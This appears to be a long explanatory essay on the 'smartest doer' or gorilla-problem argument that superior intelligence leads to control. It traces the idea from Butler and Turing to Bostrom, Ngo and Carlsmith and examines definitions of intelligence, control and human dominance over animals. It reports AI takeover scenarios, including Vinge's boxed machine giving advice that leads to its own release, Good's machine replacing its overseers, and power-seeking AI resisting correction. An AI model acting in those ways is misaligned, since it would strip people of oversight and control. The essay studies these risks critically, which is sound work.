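# The "smartest doer" argument: whether the most intelligent agent on Earth would decide its future

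## The argument and where it came from

The "smartest doer" argument concerns who would control the future of the Earth if people built artificial intelligence (AI) more intelligent than themselves. It starts by comparing humans with other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a human, yet the survival of gorillas as a species depends mostly on human decisions about where to farm and log, whether to enforce hunting bans, and how much forest to leave standing. Gorillas have no comparable power over humans. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent, and the argument extends that explanation to anything that might one day be more intelligent than humans. A "doer", or agent, is something that pursues objectives by using a model of the world to choose its actions. "Smartest doer" is an informal label. In print, the argument is called the "gorilla problem", a name from the computer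 scientist Stuart Russell, or the "second species argument", a name from the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

Five premises and a conclusion capture it:

1. Humans decide the fate of other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. In general, control of a shared world tends to pass to the most intelligent agent in it.
3. This holds whether or not that agent is human, or even alive.
4. People can build AI agents more intelligent than humanity.
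5. An agent in control shapes the world to its own goals, and an indifferent agent (one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans) gives human survival no weight.

Conclusion: such an AI would decide humanity's fate, and could end humanity without any hostility towards it.

Premise 1 is an observation and an explanation of it, and it serves mainly as evidence for premise 2. Someone who accepted premise 2 on other grounds could drop premise 1. Premise 2 is the boldest of the five because it generalizes from a single case to a rule. Its wording is "tends to", so the conclusion can be at most a tendency. Premises 2 to 4 together lead only to the conclusion that an AI would decide what happens to humans, which might be good for them. Only premise 5 explains how the outcome could be terrible even if nobody, human or machine, wished humans any harm.

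The argument has two gaps. Even if people can build such agents, they may not do so, or may not let them act. Premise 5 describes what an indifferent agent would do but doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent. The published versions differ mostly in how they handle these gaps.

### Superintelligence

Premise 4 is about superintelligence, the literature's term for an AI, or a group of AIs, far more intelligent than humans in practically every field. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, plan, reason, predict, communicate and invent.

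The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points to the brain's physical limits as a reason to think that something could far exceed humans. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, but a computer chip can run through two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. Signals in the brain travel at some hundreds of metres per second, about a million times slower than light in an optical cable. Software is also far easier to copy or edit than a brain.

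These ratios compare components, and fast components alone do not make a machine intelligent. But the ratios do make it hard to believe that human ability is at or near a natural ceiling. They do not show how far a machine could surpass human ability, or how soon.

### From Butler to Vinge

The idea is much older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early writing on AI as a catastrophic risk, begins with a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The English author Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius", and it also appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Half joking and half serious, Butler asked which creature would succeed humans in the "supremacy of the earth" and answered that humans were building it. He wrote that they were giving machines, year by year, a self-regulating power that would be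 to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", and that in the course of ages humans would find themselves the inferior race.

Butler's machines have no evil passions, jealousy or avarice, and they treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs. He expected kindness because machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He added that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which seemed very remote in 1863. His argument already includes the comparison with animals and the passing of supremacy to something not alive in the ordinary sense, but his animals are domestic ones, which are useful to their owners. The later comparison with gorillas, which have little economic use, removes that reason to expect good treatment.

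The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Two years later, Butler took the other side in the same newspaper. He now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as creatures with identities of their own and to expect "their final triumph over mankind". He called them extra limbs of the human body, and described a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. The reply that AI is a tool that extends its users, not a rival to them, is therefore almost as old as the argument.

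Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1950. In a 1951 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, Turing made the step from intelligence to control explicit. He described how machines might learn from experience and judged that they would soon surpass human abilities. Sooner or later, therefore, people would have to "expect the machines to take control". Turing's "therefore" relies on premise 2, for which he gave little argument.

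In a BBC radio talk of the same year, he said that even if we could keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. He added that being overtaken by the pig or the rat would be the same kind of danger, and that the only reason nobody worried about this was that pigs and rats had shown so little sign of becoming cleverer. This comparison expresses premise 3, that what matters is which creature ends up more intelligent, not what kind of creature it is.

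Turing did not explain how machines could get far beyond the human level. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In his best-known sentence, he called it the last invention that people need ever make. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence often omit its ending, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

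Good had already written in 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he argued that Turing's power switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend that its operators be well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. He advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one should with politicians.

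Muehlhauser also quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that governments would hand control to a machine without being tricked. Cade reasoned that a machine kept short of information would give poor advice, while one with full information would in effect run the country. Yet any nation that refused to give a machine full information would be dominated by nations that had agreed to. In this account, the most intelligent agent gains control because governments want the advantages of its advice, which is rather different from how humans gained control over gorillas.

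In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and added a comparison with wild animals. He argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge also doubted that locking it up would help. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The example illustrates well why superior intelligence might defeat physical control, though it assumes that the captors keep asking for advice and acting on it.

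### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that gave the argument its modern form. Bostrom observed that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex social organisation. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom wrote that the fate of humanity would likewise come to depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence. These few lines contain all of premises 1 to 4. They also suggest that if a modest advantage in intelligence was enough to produce such a lopsided relationship, a large one might produce something worse.

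Russell used the phrase "gorilla problem" in a TED talk in 2017 and again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He noted that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and asked whether the gorillas would now think this had been a good idea. He defines the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines substantially more intelligent than they are. This is weaker than the conclusion above because it leaves the answer open. Russell thinks humans can keep both, provided that designers build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have reason to defer to them.

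The most careful statement of the argument under its own name is by Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what human minds can do). Ngo explains human control of the planet by two things that intelligence makes possible, the coordination of complex societies and the use of advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than humans at the very tasks through which humans keep that control. If they do not want to obey, humans could drop to being the "second most powerful 'species'" on the planet, no longer able to bring about a future worth having. Ngo then admits that this version relies on several vague concepts, and replaces it with four claims:

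- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, in that they aim at outcomes humans do not want and trade off against what humans do want.
- The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that the set has a significant chance of coming true if there is no concerted effort to prevent it. His list fills both gaps in the five premises. The first two claims replace "can be built" with a forecast that people will build such AIs and that the AIs will act on goals of their own. The third is that these goals will conflict with human ones, whereas premise 5 only describes what follows if the goals leave humans out. His list also leaves out the animals. Ngo often compares AI development with human evolution, but he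 grants that the two are not fully analogous, and no step of his argument requires them to be.

Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", and replaces it with two more modest claims. The first is that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world. The second is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is therefore "playing with fire". This second claim is a judgement about how much caution is due. It can be right even if premise 2 has many exceptions, because caution can be warranted even when harm is unlikely.

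Carlsmith sets out six steps that would lead to catastrophe by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the value of power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to use. Fourth, some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent by May 2022. Both figures account for the chance that nobody builds such systems by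 2070, so neither measures confidence in the five premises. They do show that a person can take the argument very seriously and still expect things to go well.

### What the argument does without

None of these authors relies on malice, though readers tend to assume it first. Butler's machines are serene, and the danger in Ngo's version comes from goals that compete with human ones. Carlsmith expects conflict because power helps with almost any objective, so an agent with the wrong objective has a reason to gain power and to resist anyone who tries to take it away.

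The five premises also do not require the agent to be conscious. An agent, in the sense used here, needs only objectives and a model of the world. Muehlhauser quotes Good, who wrote in 1970 that if machines that cannot be conscious took over and humans died out, their society might carry on in a complex and interesting manner with nobody there to be interested. Good thought this would be pointless, but he did not think that made it less likely.

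The agent also doesn't need a robot body, at least at first. Good's machine acts by making recommendations about staffing and Vinge's prisoner by giving advice, and in both stories humans do the physical work. Something still has to keep the power stations running afterwards, so Butler's remarks about dependence still partly apply.

The argument's premises do not require a sudden leap in ability. Good's intelligence explosion made the idea of such a leap famous, and many readers think it is essential, but Carlsmith explicitly says he does not. Butler imagined the change taking ages. A slow transition would give people more time to notice and respond, which affects how likely the conclusion is.

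### How often people use it

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough measure of how common this reasoning is. It covers the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and others, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises offered for it. Two models worked independently and a third reconciled their results. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The researchers then grouped the chains on existential risk by the mechanism each relied on.

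No group matches the smartest doer argument exactly. The nearest, with 6 chains from 4 speakers, is "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", in which a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit humans, who cannot contest it. In another, with 7 chains from 6 speakers, AI makes humans obsolete and takes over as the dominant species. In the largest pessimistic group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence displaces humanity because most possible goals have no place for humans, which is close to premise 5. The pessimistic groups total 115 chains. The intelligence gap group accounts for about one in twenty of these, and the three groups together for just under a quarter, if no chain appears twice. Rebellion by hostile machines, the version familiar from films, has 4 chains. One podcast host chose all the guests, so the figures are weak evidence about experts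 in general, but they suggest that speakers usually combine the gap in intelligence with a claim about goals.

The optimists' chains dispute different premises. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which denies premise 4, or at least its urgency. Eight held that the danger lies in human misuse, because AI systems are tools without a will of their own; Butler's 1865 article had likewise treated machines as extensions of people. Three directly contradicted premise 2, arguing that control matters and intelligence does not, so a very intelligent system can remain under human direction. Three others reversed premise 5 and expected AIs to leave humanity in peace because the AIs would find humanity fascinating or lose interest in it.

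Very little of this disagreement is about values. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic chains of reasoning about existential risk and looked for the point where each pair first diverged. About two-thirds of the disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned what is good or bad. Both sides would regard the end of humanity as a disaster, but they differ over whether greater intelligence would bring control and whether anyone will soon build a machine that has it.

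## What "smartest", "doer" and "control" mean

Premise 2 is that control of a shared world tends to pass to the most intelligent agent in it. Whether this could be false depends on what "intelligent" and "control" mean. It is automatically true under one popular definition of intelligence, but under others it is an empirical claim.

### Three accounts of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared ten definitions of intelligence, most of them from psychologists. Nearly all describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings that are partly unknown. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version scores an agent by the rewards it could expect in every environment that a computer can describe, with more weight on simpler ones.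 They treat reasoning, planning and learning as causes of intelligence, so a machine could be intelligent through abilities that humans lack.

Carlsmith defines being more intelligent than humans as being better at "things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering", and states that he does not mean "achieving objectives". By this definition, a highly intelligent agent could still fail at everything it attempted because it lacked money, allies or luck.

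In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Performance alone is a poor measure, because a system with enough practice or built-in knowledge can do very well at one task and still be helpless at a new one. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same experience, the more intelligent one gains more skill. Chollet does not offer this as the "one true" definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such proposals, notes that teachers similarly call a child gifted for learning fast, not for knowing many facts.

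Children also show how much the choice of definition matters. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child adapts quickly but lacks the knowledge to avoid simple mistakes. If intelligence means learning efficiently, the child may well be more intelligent, yet adults run the household. Under this definition, a more intelligent agent could gain control only after it had had time to learn, and only if nobody had blocked it in the meantime.

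The definitions also require different evidence for premise 4, that people can build AI agents more intelligent than humanity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Chollet's approach risks being too narrow, because in practice it relies on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a set of abstract puzzles that may only measure a knack for such puzzles. Neither sort of test measures whether a machine could get its way against people who opposed it.

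### When "intelligent" already means "successful"

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

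Legg and Hutter could answer that their definition concerns how an agent would do across many environments, while Stalin succeeded in one, where he held an office that millions of people obeyed. In a village where nobody had heard of him, he might have done no better than his neighbours. This answer works if the office counts as part of the environment and not part of Stalin. But if offices, money and armies are part of the environment, a highly intelligent agent can lose to a less intelligent one that has them. Premise 2 is then no longer true by definition and needs evidence.

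Patel also considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts. Among humans, this skill does not seem to bring much power. Physicists do not run the world, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together, and he expects automated firms, rather than one brilliant machine, to outcompete people. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI might combine a physicist's understanding of abstractions with a politician's understanding of people. Patel allows that a digital mind could have a politician's skills, but argues that training a system to write code is not an obvious way to produce them.

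The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* accepts the circular version. It traces "intelligence" to Latin words meaning "choose between" and defines it as whatever allows an agent to choose what happens despite active opposition. Building something more intelligent than all humans is then the same as giving up control, with "no extra argument steps necessary", according to the post. That follows from the definition, but it moves the difficulty to premise 4, because showing that a machine was more intelligent than humanity would first require showing that it could defeat humanity's opposition. The post also says that today's language models "aren't intelligent" and that improving them is probably fine, so high scores in mathematics or programming are evidently not evidence of intelligence in this sense.

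The post also makes an argument that is not circular. Suppose that in a competitive video game every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best players, at about 14,000 points, are eight such steps above an average player at 2,000, so their odds in an otherwise even match are 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The writer concludes that being slightly but consistently better would be enough to take power from humans. But eight steps is a large advantage. A player one step ahead has odds of 3 to 1, and would win most of a long series of games but could easily lose one that mattered. The calculation also assumes that both sides start level, as they do in a video game, but contests for power seldom start that way.

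People can also fall into circularity by changing the meaning of the word partway through the argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this fault in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. They argue that the claim that machines will far surpass humans concerns general intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to an end. If so, the two claims do not combine into a valid argument. Someone could make a similar mistake with the smartest doer argument by supporting premise 4 with test scores and premise 2 with the careers of conquerors, without noticing that these are evidence of different things.

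The newsletter writer Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that podcast guests constantly move from a machine that is better at a task to one that is generally smarter, then to one that can pursue a future of its own choosing, as if these were a single claim. He writes that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness but does not establish which abilities would make humans helpless. Anyone who uses it still has to identify what the machine can do and explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it.

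This is a fair criticism of the comparison on its own. It has less force against Ngo and Carlsmith, who both propose links between intelligence and control that can be examined, though the links may be weak. Ngo names coordination and technology. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy as abilities that bring power in today's world.

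### One scale or many

Premise 2 refers to the most intelligent agent, which assumes that agents can be ranked by intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Zoologists have no single measure that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human's ability. Kelly expects AI systems to be similarly uneven because engineers cannot optimize everything at once. He points out that machines as a class outperform humans at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

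In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell accepts part of Kelly's argument, agreeing that it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. But he replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because humans allow it to.

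The reply shows that one species can have another at its mercy without being better at everything, but not which abilities made the difference. Carlsmith adds that things can be compared even if they differ in many ways, as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. That settles the easy cases, but harder ones remain. If an AI were much better than humans at mathematics and much worse at judging whom to trust, we could not predict who would win by calling it more or less intelligent. To test premise 2 on such a case, one has to name the relevant abilities before the contest, because picking them afterwards based on what the winner was good at would make the premise circular again.

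Kelly's forecast is also dated. He wrote when the best-known AI programs each did one job. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation in many languages, so breadth has required smaller trade-offs than he expected.

### Agents and tools

Carlsmith's everyday example of agency is a traveller who wants to be in New York, buys a ticket, checks when the flight leaves and gets up early to pack. Carlsmith also counts countries and corporations as agents, and calls them human because humans are the central part of them.

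A tool that only answers leaves most of this to its user. A route planner can show the quickest way to the hospital, but it does nothing if the driver goes the wrong way. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, describes the difference as one of who makes the strategy. She explains that a person using a tool has to look at the objective, decide what would achieve it and ask for each piece of work, while an agent takes over that job.

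Grace thinks of goal-directedness as a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also operates the windows, to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She also imagines a household robot made entirely of fixed reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably and look purposeful, but it would not search for a new method when the old one failed. How a system responds to an obstacle is therefore better evidence of agency than how well it performs under ordinary conditions.

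Software around an AI model can also turn a tool into an agent. According to a guide by the AI company Anthropic that Brock cites, an agent is usually just a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that uses tools repeatedly and responds to the results. The model proposes an action, another program carries it out, and the result helps determine the next proposal. The same model might only answer questions in one product and book flights in another. Brock warns against attributing feelings to such systems, and the smartest doer argument does not require them to have any. Whether existing AI systems are agents in this sense is an empirical question.

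### Control as a strategy that cannot fail

Game theorists have a notion called effectivity that makes "control" precise. A party is effective for an outcome if it has a strategy that produces that outcome whatever everyone else does. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) traces the use of the idea in modelling coalitions to Rosenthal in 1972 and to Moulin and Peleg in 1982. In symbols, a party C can force a result X if

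∃ s ∀ t : o(s, t) ∈ X

where s is a strategy for C, t is any combination of strategies for the others, and o(s, t) is what then happens. The order is important. One strategy has to work against every reply, which is much harder than having some answer to each move after seeing it.

The logician Shanxia Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, applies this test to both answers to a yes-or-no question and gets four possible positions:

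- **Full control**: the party can force either answer.
- **Positive determination**: it can force only a yes. A safety monitor may be able to trigger an emergency shutdown but unable to stop other monitors from triggering one.
- **Adverse determination**: it can force only a no. A member of a board that requires unanimity can block a motion but cannot pass one alone.
- **Full inability**: it can force neither.

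Suppose that humans either log a forest or protect it, and that the gorillas who live there either stay or move.

| | Gorillas stay | Gorillas move |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans log** | No forest; the gorillas lose their home | No forest; the gorillas live elsewhere |
| **Humans protect** | The forest stands, with gorillas | The forest stands, without gorillas |

Whether the forest stands depends only on the row, so humans have full control of that question and gorillas have full inability. Wang proves that whenever one party has full control of a question, all the others together have full inability. If humans have a strategy that guarantees the forest stands, gorillas cannot have one that guarantees it is felled, because both sides could use their strategies at once and the forest would have to be both standing and felled. Likewise, if humans can guarantee that the forest is felled, gorillas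 cannot guarantee that it stands.

Whether gorillas live in this forest is a different question, and the answer is yes in only one of the four cells. Humans can guarantee a no by logging, and the gorillas can guarantee a no by leaving, but neither can guarantee a yes. So each side has a veto, but not full control. An agent therefore has control over particular questions, and "control of the planet" is shorthand for control over many important ones.

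If humans gain a third option, to protect the forest and fence it, and the fence holds, then the gorillas stay whatever they try, and humans fully control the second question too. The gorillas are as strong and clever as before, but they have lost their veto. A new option never reduces what its inventor can force, because the old strategies are still available, but it can reduce what others can force, because their strategies must now work against one more move. So although intelligence and control are different things, intelligence can lead to control by helping an agent invent new options.

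A winning strategy also doesn't help a player who can't find it. A chess beginner may have a forced win on the board and lose anyway. A player who predicts well can even win games that nobody controls. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other if they differ, and neither can force a result. A player who could predict the other's choices would win almost every time, which in practice would look a lot like control. But the other player can make the odds even again by tossing the coin, which takes no intelligence.

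Large effects do not imply control. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria (microbes that live by photosynthesis) began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which changed the conditions for nearly all later life. They could not have chosen a world without oxygen, and they had no objective that the oxygen served. Legg and Hutter joke that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Something could also ruin the planet for humans without being intelligent, or even an agent, but that danger would need a different argument.

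### Power, and why control need not be zero-sum

Power is the means of gaining and keeping control. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Carlsmith in using the word for anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. In the forest, power makes the rows available. Humans can log because they have saws, roads and permits. An intelligent agent without power might think of an excellent row but be unable to play it. Grace lists things other than intelligence that help an agent gain power and resources: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. Grace points out that AI systems might have few of these.

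Grace also says that control "is not zero sum", although arguments about AI risk seem to rest on the assumption that it is. Wang's theorem supports that assumption for a single yes-or-no question, since if one party has full control, the others have none. Across many questions, the total amount of control is not fixed. In matching pennies, neither player controls the result alone, but together they can choose a match or a mismatch. Inventions also give people control over new questions. For example, nobody could decide whether smallpox would survive until there was a vaccine. An AI that gained a great deal of power might leave humans with more control than they have now, or with much less.

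Bales separates power over others from power to do things. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach does not disempower them. He describes three ways AI could disempower humans. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation deprives people of the ability to build a good life, for instance by cutting off food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilization develops. The smartest doer argument is mainly about disenfranchisement. Disenfranchised humans could be comfortable, like gorillas in a well-guarded reserve, as long as whoever ran the reserve chose to maintain it.

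### A version of premise 2 that could be false

These definitions let us state premise 2 without circularity: when agents share a world and want incompatible things, the agent that is better at learning, planning, reasoning, predicting, communicating and inventing tends, over time, to gain enough power to control the questions on which they conflict, even if it starts with less power than the others.

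Grace distinguishes two theories about who gains control. One is that those who already have more control tend to get an even greater share. The other is that more intelligent agents gain on those who started with more control. The first theory would favour humans, who currently own the property, cast the votes and run the armies, and only the second would favour a newly built AI.

Stated this way, the premise has counterexamples. Grace notes that elephants have not won out over gnats and do not obviously have more control over their environment. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but Carlsmith observes that they never controlled the fate of mice. Someone who defines intelligence as getting one's way would have to say that elephants are no more intelligent than gnats. If intelligence is instead a set of abilities, the premise's defenders have to explain what humans have that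 elephants and chimpanzees lack.

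## Why humans came to dominate other animals

The observation in premise 1, that humans decide the fate of other animals, is largely true of big animals but much less true of small ones. The explanation, that humans are more intelligent, is more doubtful, because many researchers who study human evolution think that humans owe their position mainly to cooperation and to knowledge passed down through generations.

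### How far human dominance goes

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea had a total weight, or biomass, of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. Humans also move more than all land animals combined, measured as weight multiplied by distance travelled (*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, 2025).

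Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives humans' share of mammal biomass as 36 per cent, livestock and pets' as 59 per cent, and wild mammals' as 5 per cent. The world's dogs weigh as much as all its wild land mammals. The figures for wild mammals are rough because population counts cover only about 6 per cent of land mammal species, but better counts would be very unlikely to raise the wild share to 10 per cent.

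The biomass figures are evidence of human dominance because so much of the total depends on human decisions. A species' share of biomass does not by itself show how much control it has. Cattle make up 38 per cent of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans do, but farmers decide how many cattle there are, what they eat and when they die.

Large wild animals began to disappear long before modern farming. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, 11 survived. In each region, the extinctions tended to follow the arrival of humans. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, the Americas starting about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

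The main rival explanation is climate change. Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier ice ages brought climate swings at least as severe without disproportionately wiping out large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years, through all those swings, before they vanished from the continent. Genetic evidence also favours the human explanation. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed past population sizes from the genomes of 139 surviving large species and found declines in 91 per cent of them. The timing fitted the spread of humans better than changes in climate. The dispute is not over, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) still treats environmental change as a contributor. But an explanation based on climate alone would have to show why so many large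 species survived every earlier ice age and then died out in the last one.

These extinctions show that humans had an enormous effect on other animals, but not that they controlled the outcome. Hunters who killed the last mammoths in a valley presumably did not want to run out of mammoths. Recent recoveries are better evidence that humans can make animal populations shrink or grow as they choose. For centuries Europeans wanted fewer wolves and reduced their number. Since the early 1960s, the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800 per cent and the number of European bison by more than 16,000 per cent, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance.

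By contrast, very few mammals weighing between one and nine kilograms went extinct in the same 50,000 years, and plants and invertebrates lost few species. Small animals breed quickly, hide easily and offer a hunter little meat. People have cleared rats from some islands, but rats still live in almost every large city after centuries of traps and poison. Despite insecticides, drained swamps and bed nets, mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

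Humans have even less control over microbes. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a paper that questions the evolutionary value of intelligence, cites an estimate that the world's bacteria contain 70 billion tonnes of carbon. All living humans contain about 66 million tonnes, roughly a thousandth as much. Smallpox is the famous exception to this lack of control. Vaccinators eradicated it in the 1970s, helped by the fact that the virus infected only humans and one vaccination gave long protection. Few other human diseases have been so well suited to eradication.

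So the observation in premise 1 is too broad. Humans can decide whether most large animal species survive, as well as a few small ones whose biology makes this easier.

### Cleverness or inherited knowledge

The usual explanation for human dominance is the reasoning ability of individuals. Its best-known version is the "cognitive niche" theory of the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker. In their view, other animals have mental skills suited to particular surroundings, while humans can reason about cause and effect anywhere. A person who enters a new habitat builds a mental model of it, thinks up a trap, a poison or a weapon, and improves the design by trial and error. Learning from other people makes this easier, but according to the theory, humans succeed mainly through improvised reasoning.

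In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans succeed through cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until the result exceeds what any one person could invent. They think individual intelligence can't explain this success because no human is nearly clever enough.

Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where midwinter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of this region made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed with bone needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread, which helped keep their boots watertight. They burned seal fat in stone lamps with wicks of moss. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, covered most of the hole with snow, and fixed a wisp of down over the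 remaining gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. A person could learn any one of these skills, but someone newly stranded there would need nearly all of them at once.

The British explorer Sir John Franklin reached the island in 1846 with two ships, supplies for three years and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships, and every member of the expedition died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived and spent two winters on the island. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

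Boyd and colleagues call such cases the "lost European explorer experiment". Another of their examples is Burke and Wills's 1860 expedition into the Australian interior. Burke and Wills died after living largely on the seeds of a fern called nardoo. The seeds are poisonous unless properly prepared, though local people ate them safely. A third man, John King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in.

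These cases are imperfect experiments. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed, many of them probably ill, while the Inuit lived in small groups, so a cleverer crew might also have starved.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a cleaner test because they lost and regained important tools while living in the same place, with no change in their intelligence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about forty years, the survivors had no kayaks, bows and arrows or fish spears. They remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them, even though fish were plentiful and the population was shrinking. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit took up the tools at once, and their numbers grew.

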